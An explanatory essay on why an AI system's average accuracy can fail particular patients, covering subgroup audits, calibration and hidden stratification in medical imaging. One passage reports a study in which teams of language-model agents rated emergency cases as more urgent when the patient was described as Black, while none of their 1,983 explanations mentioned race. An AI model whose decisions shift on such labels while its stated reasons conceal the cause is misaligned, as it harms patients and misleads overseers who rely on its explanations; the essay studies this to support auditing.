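# Why a good record on a category of patients can fail the next patient, and what follows for trusting AI systems

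## What an average record says about a single case

A doctor choosing a treatment or test for one patient relies mostly on results from earlier patients, such as a comparison of two drugs in thirty thousand people or a check of a diagnostic program against a thousand biopsies. Fuller and Flores (2015) describe this as medicine's standard model of prediction, in which doctors generalise from the outcomes of a group to a population and then apply the population's figure to the particular patient. People who trust an AI system with a new task because it handled similar tasks well reason the same way. Applying the overall figure to a single case can mislead, because a figure that is true of the group can be badly wrong for a recognisable part of it.

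A track record is the observed results of a treatment, model or agent over past cases in a named category. A program that read 950 of 1,000 chest X-rays correctly has a track record of 95% on chest X-rays. A subgroup, or stratum, is a part of the category whose members share a feature, recorded or not. For example, chest X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine form a subgroup. The case mix is the proportion of cases in each subgroup. An intensive care unit may take most of its X-rays at the bedside, while an outpatient clinic takes hardly any that way.

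### The overall score as a weighted average

An overall score is the sum of each subgroup's share multiplied by the accuracy within it. With w for the share and a for the accuracy, and subgroups numbered 1 to k:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

In a constructed example, a program reads 1,000 X-rays. Of these, 900 are ordinary films, and it reads 891 (99%) of them correctly. The other 100 are bedside films, and it reads 59 of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. If the program moves to a hospital where half of all films are taken at the bedside, and it stays equally accurate on each kind of film, its overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 79%.

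Although the shares and subgroup scores determine the 95%, nobody can work back from the 95% to the subgroup scores. A program would have the same total if it read both kinds of film at 95%, or if it were perfect on the 900 and no better than a coin toss on the 100. A 95% record over 1,000 cases includes 50 errors, and all 50 could fall on one subgroup of 50 patients for whom the program is never right.

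*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), a paper on AI in high-stakes settings, defines accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response to an input "sampled from a given distribution", so accuracy depends on that distribution. The paper recommends routinely breaking the figure down by sub-population and comparing the test data with the data the system will receive in use.

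Two systems with the same overall accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. In *NIBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse brain-imaging data, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-astra each judged 73.1% of scientific conclusions correctly once they had access to the data, but they tended towards different mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a definite verdict 18 times when the evidence was inconclusive, and gave no definite verdict 11 times when the evidence supported one. Someone worried mainly about overclaiming needs the first of these counts, which can't be worked out from the overall accuracy.

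### Sensitivity, specificity and the rest

A diagnostic test can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and percentage correct doesn't distinguish between these errors. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate more detailed measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. This was an external validation, meaning a test on patients from a population not used to build the model.

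With the cut-off at a 10% probability of cancer, ADNEX classified 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. It classified 316 as low risk, of whom 296 had a benign tumour and 20 had cancer. The usual measures of accuracy can be calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the model flags | 414 of 434 (95%) |
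| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the model clears | 296 of 460 (64%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged women who have cancer | 414 of 578 (72%) |
| Accuracy | Share of all women whom the model classifies correctly | 710 of 894 (79%) |

The modest specificity is deliberate. With a 10% cut-off, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman with cancer, because missing a cancer is much worse.

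A woman with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value. Sensitivity is calculated among women known to have cancer, and she doesn't have a diagnosis yet. The predictive value, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, starts from the model's output, which she has. It is also the figure least likely to hold in another clinic. Nearly half the women in the test had cancer. In a clinic where one in ten does, and on the generous assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, ADNEX would flag about 95 of the 100 cancers and about 321 of the 900 benign tumours among 1,000 women. A positive result would then be right 23% of the time instead of 72%. Accuracy would fall from 79% to 67%, because it is again a weighted average, here across women with and without cancer.

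The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91, which means that for a random pair of women, one with cancer and one without, it gives the higher probability to the one with cancer 91 times in 100. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it would stay at 0.91 if somebody divided every ADNEX probability by 100, even though no woman would then appear to be at risk. ADNEX's actual probabilities were too low in the new patients, who had 23% more cancers than the model predicted, but the AUC did not reflect this error.

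The average treatment effect, a common summary of a treatment's benefit, is the difference in mean outcome between treated and untreated groups, or between groups on rival treatments. Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren, in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), re-analysed data from 30,510 heart-attack patients in GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs. Mortality was 6.3% with tPA and 7.3% with streptokinase, an average benefit of 1.0 percentage point. The benefit was 0.2 points in the quarter of patients at lowest risk and 2.4 points in the quarter at highest risk. Trialists call such non-random variation heterogeneity of treatment effect.

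### Why a good record fails the next patient

Suppose the X-ray program, with its 95% record, misreads the next film. The patient may belong to the weak subgroup. Of the 50 errors in the original record, 41 were on bedside films and 9 on the rest. A bedside patient had a 59% chance of a correct reading, not 95%. When nobody has labelled the weak subgroup, researchers call the problem hidden stratification, and the user may have no way to tell that the patient is in it.

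A change in the case mix works differently. At the hospital where half the films come from the bedside, errors rise from 50 per 1,000 to 210, though each bedside film is no riskier than before. The risk has risen for a patient when all we know is that they had a chest X-ray. In the extreme case, the new patient belongs to a subgroup that never appeared in the record, so its share was zero and we have no accuracy figure to put into the formula.

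A longer record does not solve this problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a theorem on how often a sample of past forecasts will make a forecaster look more accurate than they are. If someone's probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on average across a population, then at most about a tenth of the possible samples of 200 cases will show an error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 will. A long record is therefore reassuring about cases that can be regarded as drawn from the same population. No amount of data from the old hospital can establish whether the new hospital's patients are such cases, because that depends on the new hospital.

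The failure may also have been one of the program's ordinary errors. The program misreads one ordinary film in a hundred, so among 900 of them about nine patients get a wrong reading, with nothing that sets them apart, or nothing anyone has noticed. One bad outcome can't show which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy: having a radiologist read the bedside films, re-estimating the score for the new hospital, or deciding whether one error in a hundred is tolerable.

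### The reference class problem

So far the patient's subgroup has been obvious, but real patients belong to many subgroups at once. A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency someone uses to judge a new case. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives a medical example of the difficulty in choosing one. In a certain population, 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years. A woman from that population may also have diabetes, smoke, or be an athlete, and each of those classes has its own rate, so it is unclear which rate applies to her. The 3% also need not be any member's own risk, because the rate would be the same if 3% of the population were certain to have a heart attack and the other 97% were certain not to.

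Devanesan traces the problem to the logician John Venn in 1866. In one of Venn's examples, which uses invented numbers, nine in ten English people come to harm by living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite answers about whether a consumptive Englishman should go. Venn thought they do not really contradict each other, because each describes a long series of people, not this man. It would be sensible to collect figures on consumptive English people, if there are enough of them.

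Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Probability and Induction*, turned this into a rule that one should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a man of forty with tuberculosis, that means the death rate among men of forty with tuberculosis, rather than the rate for all men of forty or for everyone with the disease. A careful physician will order an X-ray and narrow the class further, to patients whose lungs look like this man's. The physician can ignore features that don't change the death rate, such as the first letter of the patient's surname.

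Reichenbach defended the rule by counting successes. To apply his arithmetic to patients, suppose that half the patients in some class die. A doctor who always predicts death is right half the time. Now split the class into two groups of equal size, one where a quarter die and one where three quarters do. A doctor who predicts survival in the low-risk group and death in the high-risk group is right 75% of the time. In Reichenbach's account, the probability still belongs to the class, and the prediction for one patient is a wager. Choosing a good class makes such wagers succeed more often over many cases.

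Devanesan, drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek, argues that treating probability as a doctor's degree of belief about this patient does not avoid the problem of choosing a class. A probability that only has to be consistent with the doctor's other beliefs is no guide to anything, and if evidence has to constrain it, the doctor must again ask which class the evidence should come from. The class rate is the best available guess when it is all the doctor knows about the patient, but that is rarely the case.

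Thorn (2019) says in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that most people still accept Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with good figures. The well-known objection is the case of the consumptive Englishman. He belongs to two classes with good figures, but there are none for their overlap. Neither class is narrower than the other, so the rule gives no answer. Such cases are common in medicine. Devanesan mentions a patient on two drugs, each with a known effect alone. Together the effects may add up, cancel out or do harm, and without evidence on how they interact, there is no rational way to derive a figure for the pair from the two separate rates.

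Statistical models reduce the problem somewhat. A model can consider age, diabetes and smoking together and estimate the risk for a combination that has seldom or never occurred, by assuming some pattern in how the features combine. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* therefore focuses on choosing a method rather than a class, specifically a method whose predictions have matched the observed totals on the sets of cases that matter. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which sets matter. Good methods can also disagree about the same patient. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a paper on the European Union's accuracy rules for high-risk AI, argues that models with similarly high accuracy cannot make a meaningful decision on a case where they disagree sharply.

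Reichenbach's rule requires reliable statistics, but he set no minimum number of cases. Every feature that makes a class more like the patient also makes it smaller. This tension between relevance and sample size affects every later step in judging a record, whether the task is to check a named subgroup or to estimate one person's benefit from a drug. In the MEMTAB volume, Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues observe that evidence-based medicine has traditionally used the whole trial population as the class, partly because conventional subgroup analysis has well-known weaknesses. The X-ray program read 59 of 100 bedside films correctly, so its true accuracy on such films plausibly lies between 49% and 68%, at the 95% confidence level. Perhaps ten of those films are of patients over eighty with a pacemaker. If the program read six of the ten correctly, the range widens to between about 30% and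 a little over 80%, so on such patients it could be much worse than a coin toss or fairly good.

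## Checking performance in subgroups that can be named in advance

The X-ray program's weakness on bedside films is easy to find, because hospitals record which machine took each film. Anyone with the program's answers, the correct answers and the machine records can split the results by machine and see 59% for bedside films and 99% for the others. Researchers call such recorded facts metadata, which also includes the patient's age and sex, the scanner model and the hospital. An audit of known subgroups splits the results in the same way, but more carefully. The auditor chooses the groups and the measures, counts the cases, calculates an uncertainty interval for each score, compares each group with the remaining cases, and reports every group, including those with too few cases to judge.

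### Choosing the groups

A subgroup is worth checking if poor performance in it would change what somebody does. A hospital that learns its system does poorly on bedside films can send those films to a radiologist. Disease subtype and severity nearly always meet this criterion. A cancer-detection program that finds large tumours but misses small ones may have good overall sensitivity, yet be a poor choice for a clinic that wants to detect cancer early.

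Subgroups defined by treatment already given are easier to overlook. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, mention chest X-ray collections in which some patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. A program can score well on these X-rays by detecting the drain. Doctors need the diagnosis before inserting a drain, so the relevant score is the one for patients without drains. Similarly, a program can score well on skin images by detecting marks that dermatologists have drawn beside the lesions.

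Scanners, imaging protocols and hospitals belong on the list because a model trained on images from one source often does worse on images from another. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite examples of this in chest X-rays, retinal images, brain scans and skin photographs.

The need to check performance by age, sex and ethnicity is less obvious for some tasks, since doctors may see no reason for a fracture detector to work differently in men and women. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, recommend reporting these details anyway. Models can recognise a patient's sex and race from an image without being trained to, and may use them as a shortcut, so a doctor's sense of which features matter is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

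Some weaknesses appear only in a combination, such as older women scanned at one site. But two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, three hospitals and two kinds of film make 240 groups, and a test set of 1,000 films would have an average of about four in each. The auditor should choose which combinations to test before seeing the results, and have a reason for each. Someone who browses the scores and then tests the worst-looking group will often find a "significant" weakness where none exists.

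### Choosing the measures

As the ADNEX example showed, accuracy changes with prevalence (how common the disease is), so it is a poor way to compare groups where prevalence differs. A program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% in every group would be right for 80% of patients in a group where half have the disease, and for 72% in a group where a tenth do.

This happens with real data too. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who describe *meval*, a public toolbox for auditing medical-imaging models, trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions and tested it on held-out images. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but the differences mainly followed how common malignancy was in each. The AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, did not differ significantly.

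Each measure answers its own question, and each can mislead in its own way when an auditor compares groups.

| Measure | Question it answers | What can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the model right? | Prevalence |
| Sensitivity | What share of sick patients does it find? | Severity of disease, and the cut-off |
| Specificity | What share of healthy patients does it clear? | How many healthy patients have look-alike conditions, and the cut-off |
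| Positive predictive value | How often is a positive result right? | Prevalence, and the cut-off |
| AUC | Does it rank sick patients above healthy ones in this group? | Severity of disease |
| Calibration | Do its probabilities match what happens? | Group size, with the usual error score |

A group can have a normal AUC and still get worse decisions. In their second example, Sutariya and Petersen trained a model on chest X-rays and examined its "no finding" label, which marks a film as clear. Here a false positive is a sick patient whom the model passes as healthy, so low specificity is dangerous. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, while the AUC did not. The model ranked films about equally well in each group, but its single cut-off produced a different balance of errors in each. Moving the cut-off may help with a problem like this, whereas poor ranking calls for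 a better model. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports advice from researchers who want vendors to publish their cut-offs for this reason. They also doubt that any one fairness measure will suit all problems.

A model can look badly calibrated for a minority group simply because the group is small. The usual summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates. Chance alone creates such gaps. If the true risk in a band is 30%, as the model predicts, the observed rate will miss 30% by about 1 percentage point on average with 1,000 patients, and by about 11 with ten. The meval toolbox offers a version of the score that corrects for this effect of sample size.

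### Counting cases and computing intervals

Even before anyone scores a subgroup, the overall figure limits how bad its score can be. The worst case is the one in which every error falls on that subgroup:

lowest possible subgroup score = 1 − (1 − overall score) ÷ subgroup's share

If the result is negative, the lowest possible score is zero. Walston and colleagues apply this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray program with an average published sensitivity of 84%. Women made up an average of 47% of the patients, so sensitivity among women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients make up about 14% of a typical dataset, so sensitivity among them could be zero. (Strictly, these should be shares of the patients with the disease, because sensitivity is measured only on them.) The program is very unlikely to miss every sick Asian patient, but the overall figure doesn't rule it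 out.

To narrow the range for sensitivity, the auditor needs enough patients who have the disease. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs 139 patients with tuberculosis to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. In one study from Lesotho and South Africa, a tenth of the patients had tuberculosis, so reaching 139 cases in each sex would require about 1,400 patients of each sex. The study had 1,232 in all. By the same standard, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small to analyse by sex. The standard is lenient for comparing the sexes, because the difference between two scores that are each uncertain by 5 points is uncertain by about 7.

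An interval shows how much a small group leaves open. Suppose a program is right on 34 of 40 patients in some group, or 85%. The familiar textbook method gives a 95% interval of 74% to 96%, but it works badly for small groups and for scores near 100%. If the program were right on all 40, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 40 cases could prove perfection. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p for the observed score, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

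(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 34 out of 40, this gives about 71% to 93%. With only 40 cases, we can't tell whether the program fails on nearly three patients in ten or on one in fourteen. For 40 out of 40, the lower end is 91%.

If a record shows no failures in n independent cases, the highest failure rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the fact that, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 cases without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%.

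That bound applies to a new case only if the 300 cases are like it. If only 20 of them are, the relevant record is no failures in 20. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 15%, and the exact calculation puts it at about 14%. A system that fails on one such case in seven would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 20 without a failure. The other 280 successes help only to the extent that we have reason to think the system works the same way on both kinds of case.

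Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend test sets of at least several hundred cases, and ideally thousands. They examined eight medical-imaging competitions that scored each entry on two test sets. In five of them, the noise between the two scores was larger than the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10%. An auditor should expect even more noise in the score for a subgroup that makes up a twentieth of a test set.

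### Comparing each group with the remaining cases

Comparing a group's score with the overall score understates the gap between that group and everyone else, because the overall score includes the group. The larger the group, the more the comparison understates the gap. At the hospital where half the films come from the bedside, the X-ray program scores 59% on bedside films and 79% overall, a gap of 20 points. Its score on the remaining films is 99%, so the real gap is 40 points.

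Comparing every group with every other creates a different problem because it requires so many tests. With 20 groups, there are 190 pairs. Meval instead compares each group with a complement, which takes 20 tests. For a group defined by one feature, the complement is everyone else. For a combination of features, the toolbox uses a narrower complement. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25, which leaves out young men and older women. This can make a gap clearer, but it can't show whether age, sex or their combination is responsible, so an auditor who finds a gap should also look at the groups left out.

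To test whether a performance gap could be due to chance, meval shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the gap each time. If shuffled labels often produce a gap as large as the observed one, that gap is weak evidence of a real difference between groups. The software scales each gap by its expected noise, so that groups of different sizes can be compared fairly, and corrects for the number of tests. It needs only a table of predictions, correct answers and metadata, so a hospital can run the audit without access to the model. The user sets a minimum group size and a limit on how many features can be combined to define a group.

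A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. Suppose the program that is right on 34 of 40 patients (85%) in one group is right on 552 of the remaining 600 (92%). The difference is 7 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 21 points worse to 1 point better. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are still compatible with a serious weakness. Varoquaux and Cheplygina warn against reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect, and add that with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. It is better to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, for example 5 points, and then check whether the interval rules out a gap that large. In meval's chest X-ray example, which had a test set of 1,757 films across five racial groups, the lack of a significant AUC gap does not establish that the AUCs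 were equal.

A useful report gives, for each group, the number of patients, the number with the disease, the cut-off, the score and its interval. Without the counts, a reader can't tell a score of 85% based on 40 patients from the same score based on 4,000. The report should also count the patients whose age, sex or ethnicity nobody recorded.

### What regulators ask for and what studies report

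In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell an AI-enabled medical device. The FDA issued its main document on testing such devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on 7 January 2025, and it is still a draft marked "Not for Implementation". According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft recommends that companies write a statistical plan in advance, with subgroup analyses, and validate the device on data from sites that did not supply the training data.

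The FDA placed the final version of the guidance on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Finalising it won't require companies to report subgroup results, because such guidance isn't binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the agency's final guidance of August 2025, on planned changes to AI devices, as nonbinding recommendations.

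The Research Service reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market because the agency found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Walston and colleagues point out that authorisation means a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but does not establish that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups of patients. They urge researchers to follow current reporting standards, including TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models.

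Most published studies fall well short of a subgroup audit. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 broke down their patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 (14% of the total) gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for the same groups. Fifty-nine did so for sex, 40 for age and 8 for ethnicity. Another 27 studies reported performance by age without the number of patients in each age group.

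The review found no sign that newer studies were more likely to report subgroup performance, or that manufacturer funding made a difference. A single author carried out the search, which ended in November 2024, so the review may have missed some studies, but that probably doesn't explain the gap between 545 and 77.

Counts based on FDA records look somewhat better, but they use a looser measure. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reports an analysis by Siontis and colleagues of about 900 authorised devices, roughly 500 of which had a clinical performance study. Information on sex subgroups was available for 145 of these studies (28.7%) and on age subgroups for 117 (23.2%), or about 16% and 13% of all the devices. "Information" may mean only how many men and women took part.

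Prospective trials, which follow new patients, are rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, and three to a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, including five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, which leaves few patients in each subgroup.

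The figure of 34 is approximate. The paper's own breakdown classes four of the trials as retrospective, which leaves 30, but the search relied on trial links in the FDA's device summaries, so it would have missed trials that the summaries don't mention. Either way, a hospital deciding whether to buy one of these devices will usually have to run the subgroup audit itself. Some groups will be missing from the published evidence altogether. For example, 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women.

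### Equal averages and unequal treatment

A system can pass an audit that compares group averages and still treat two otherwise identical patients differently. Suppose the correct urgency for an emergency patient is level 3, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A system assigns level 2 when the notes describe the patient as Black and level 4 when they describe the patient as White. It is off by one level each time, so the average size of its errors is the same for both groups, but the patient described as Black would see a doctor much sooner.

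In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found a milder version of this in teams of AI agents. From each of 120 real emergency cases, they wrote versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. In each team, five copies of one language model assessed the case separately and discussed it for two rounds, and a final step turned their answers into one decision. The study covered five models and four team layouts. The layout determined which agents could read each other's answers.

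In all 20 combinations of model and layout, the team rated the Black version as more urgent on average. The gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. If every change were a single level, a gap of 0.05 would mean that changing "White" to "Black" raised the urgency in five more cases per 100 than it lowered it. An emergency department has limited staff, so any benefit to Black patients from being moved up the queue would come with delays for others.

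An audit of accuracy would have missed the pattern, because on the 60 cases with a reference triage level, the average error for the two versions differed by less than 0.05 of a level in every combination. Four of the five models were slightly more accurate on the Black version, because they tended to underrate urgency and the label raised their ratings.

The strongest evidence is the consistent direction of the changes in triage level. When the models worked alone, changing the race label changed the triage level in 6% to 11% of readings. The models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, so some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. But random variation would not favour one direction, and with Llama, 99 of 110 changes made the Black version more urgent. The 20 combinations all used the same 120 cases from one source, so they are not independent confirmations. Wang and colleagues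 present their figures as descriptive and do not claim that they hold for every clinical system.

The obvious fixes did little to reduce the gap. Adding an instruction to be fair at the final step changed it by at most about 0.02 of a level, as did deleting every mention of race at that step. By then the agents had already passed on triage levels and test orders that reflected the label. Asking each agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Reading the agents' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. In a further run with two of the models, the researchers collected 1,983 explanations from cases where the two versions got different triage levels, and none mentioned race.

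Removing the race label before any agent sees the case necessarily closes the gap, and it left accuracy about the same. Wang and colleagues also tried showing each agent a version of the case with a different label. When every agent read all the others, this cut the disagreement between agents who saw "Black" and agents who saw "White" by 67% to 94%, but when each agent read only the one before it, the disagreement grew in three of the five models. These figures describe disagreement within the team, because a mixed team produces only one final decision and there is no second one to compare it with.

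Auditors should therefore run the complete system on matched versions of the same case and compare the final decisions. Testing each model separately is not enough, because the layout that produced the largest gap differed from model to model. Matched testing requires a feature that the auditor can change while leaving everything else alone. Race can be a single word in a written case summary, but a patient's age affects the whole of a chest X-ray, so an auditor of the X-ray program would have to compare groups of different patients instead.

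## Finding subgroups that nobody labelled

If the hospital had no record of which machine took each film, the X-ray program would still score 95% overall, and nobody would know how to split that score by subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for this problem in medical imaging. The full version has the same title (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). Epidemiologists already called a similar problem with diagnostic tests "spectrum effects".

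People who build a dataset choose a short list of labels, and one label often covers cases that look different and need different care. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the middle of the lung or at its edges. If the test set has only that one label, a model can miss most cases of a rare type and still score well. Serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the patients a model misses may be those whom a missed diagnosis harms most.

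### Why some subgroups do worse

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give four reasons a model can do worse on a subgroup: the subgroup is rare in the training data, its labels are unreliable, its distinguishing features are subtle, or it lacks a spurious correlate. A spurious correlate is something that often accompanies the disease in the data without being part of it, and a model can learn to detect it instead of the disease.

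The researchers tested the effects of rarity and bad labels on CIFAR-100, which contains 60,000 everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five subclasses. They trained the model on only the broad classes. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they gave a quarter of the mountain photographs random labels, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, and accuracy on the broad class fell from 87% to 82%.

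Even with the data intact, the worst subclass could score more than 30 points below its broad class. Shuffling the subclass labels within each broad class reduced the variance between subclasses by an average of 66%, so most of that variance reflected real differences between the kinds of object rather than chance.

A hip-fracture model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital missed a larger share of rare and subtle fractures. Overall, its AUC was 0.994 and its sensitivity on 643 fractures was 98.1%. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The model found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, compared with 99.6% of the severely displaced fractures, which radiologists need little help finding. Because there were only 38 subtle fractures, the model's true sensitivity on them could be anywhere from about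 76% to 96%. The AUCs for these subgroups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so an auditor who checked only the AUC would have missed the weakness.

MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays, shows the effect of poor labels. Radiologists had marked each case normal or abnormal during routine work. A later review found that they had marked 92% of fracture cases as abnormal, but only 60% of cases with degenerative joint disease. A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.98 for metal implants, although metal appeared in only 11% of abnormal cases and degenerative disease in 43%. Metal is bright and sharp-edged on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect it from few examples. The model's weakness on degenerative disease probably harms few patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

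The chest-drain result is much more worrying. The researchers tested how well a public model trained on 112,120 chest films detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A positive result was right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without.

An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but a patient with a drain is already being treated and is at little further risk. The model did best on patients with drains, who no longer needed it, and they made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. A larger test set from the same source would have given the same misleadingly high average.

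The drain probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too.

### Three ways to search

Someone who suspects a hidden subgroup can ask experts to write a fuller list of subclasses and label each test case by subclass. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, and used it for the hip and MURA results. It gives an exact score for every subclass on the list, but misses any subclass the experts didn't think of. Labelling is also expensive, and a new treatment or device can make the list out of date.

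In error auditing, a reviewer looks through the model's mistakes for something they share. This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Of the X-ray program's 50 errors, 41 were on bedside films, though only 100 of the 1,000 films came from the bedside. A reviewer could notice this without machine records, because bedside films usually look different. But if only 10 of the 1,000 films came from the bedside, and the error rates stayed the same, about 4 of 14 errors would be on them. A reviewer could easily overlook four films, particularly if the feature they shared was less obvious.

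The remaining approach is to have an algorithm propose the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images by the numbers that the model computes for each one just before its final answer. They used k-means, a standard method that gathers points around a chosen number of centres, and tried between two and five groups. For each number of groups, they picked the two groups with more than 100 images each whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

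Clustering worked well for pneumothorax. Patients with drains made up 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so anyone comparing the two sets of films would probably have noticed the drains. It failed on MURA. Metal appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%, so a reviewer comparing them would have learned almost nothing about the model's weakness. Clustering can only separate a subgroup that stands out in the features it uses. Some differences between patients don't appear in an image, so no search of the images will find them.

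### How a modern discovery method works

Much later work builds on *Domino* (2022), a method for finding groups of images on which a model makes systematic errors. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a simplified version to audit a chest X-ray model.

Bissoto and colleagues first converted each image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar images get similar values. For this they used CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and text, rather than the model under audit. An outside model can pick up things unrelated to the diagnosis, such as tubes and markers. They then shortened the lists and added the audited model's own prediction for each image.

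Next, the algorithm sorts the images into a fixed number of groups, in this case 15. It assumes that each group has a share of the images, a typical range of embeddings and a typical range of predictions. For any one image, it adds up the following product over all the groups:

group's share × P(embedding, given the group) × P(prediction, given the group)^γ

It adjusts the groups until these sums, taken across all the images, are as large as possible. The exponent γ sets how much the predictions matter. At zero they don't count, and the higher γ is, the more the groups separate the images by the answer the model gave.

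The original Domino also uses the correct labels, so a group can form around, say, sick patients whom the model classified as healthy. Bissoto and colleagues left the labels out so that a hospital could assign new patients to groups before knowing their diagnosis.

The auditor then compares performance in each group with performance on all the other images. This comparison should use images that played no part in forming the groups, because an algorithm can always find some group in the data it has already seen where performance was poor by chance.

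Finally, somebody has to work out what the members of a group have in common. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing language-model systems, explains that Domino compares the group's embeddings with those of many candidate phrases and picks the closest. Bissoto and colleagues looked for recorded facts that were noticeably more or less common in the group. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) looked for words that appeared more often in the records of misread films than in those of correctly read films with the same diagnosis.

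### An audit of 223,228 chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues used CheXpert Plus, a set of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich metadata, and trained a model to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They used 22,263 images to form the groups and another 22,281 to measure performance. At its cut-off, the model had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts.

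The gaps between the 15 discovered groups were much wider than those between 17 groups defined by metadata such as age, sex, race, body mass index and the direction of the X-ray beam.

| | Discovered groups | Metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
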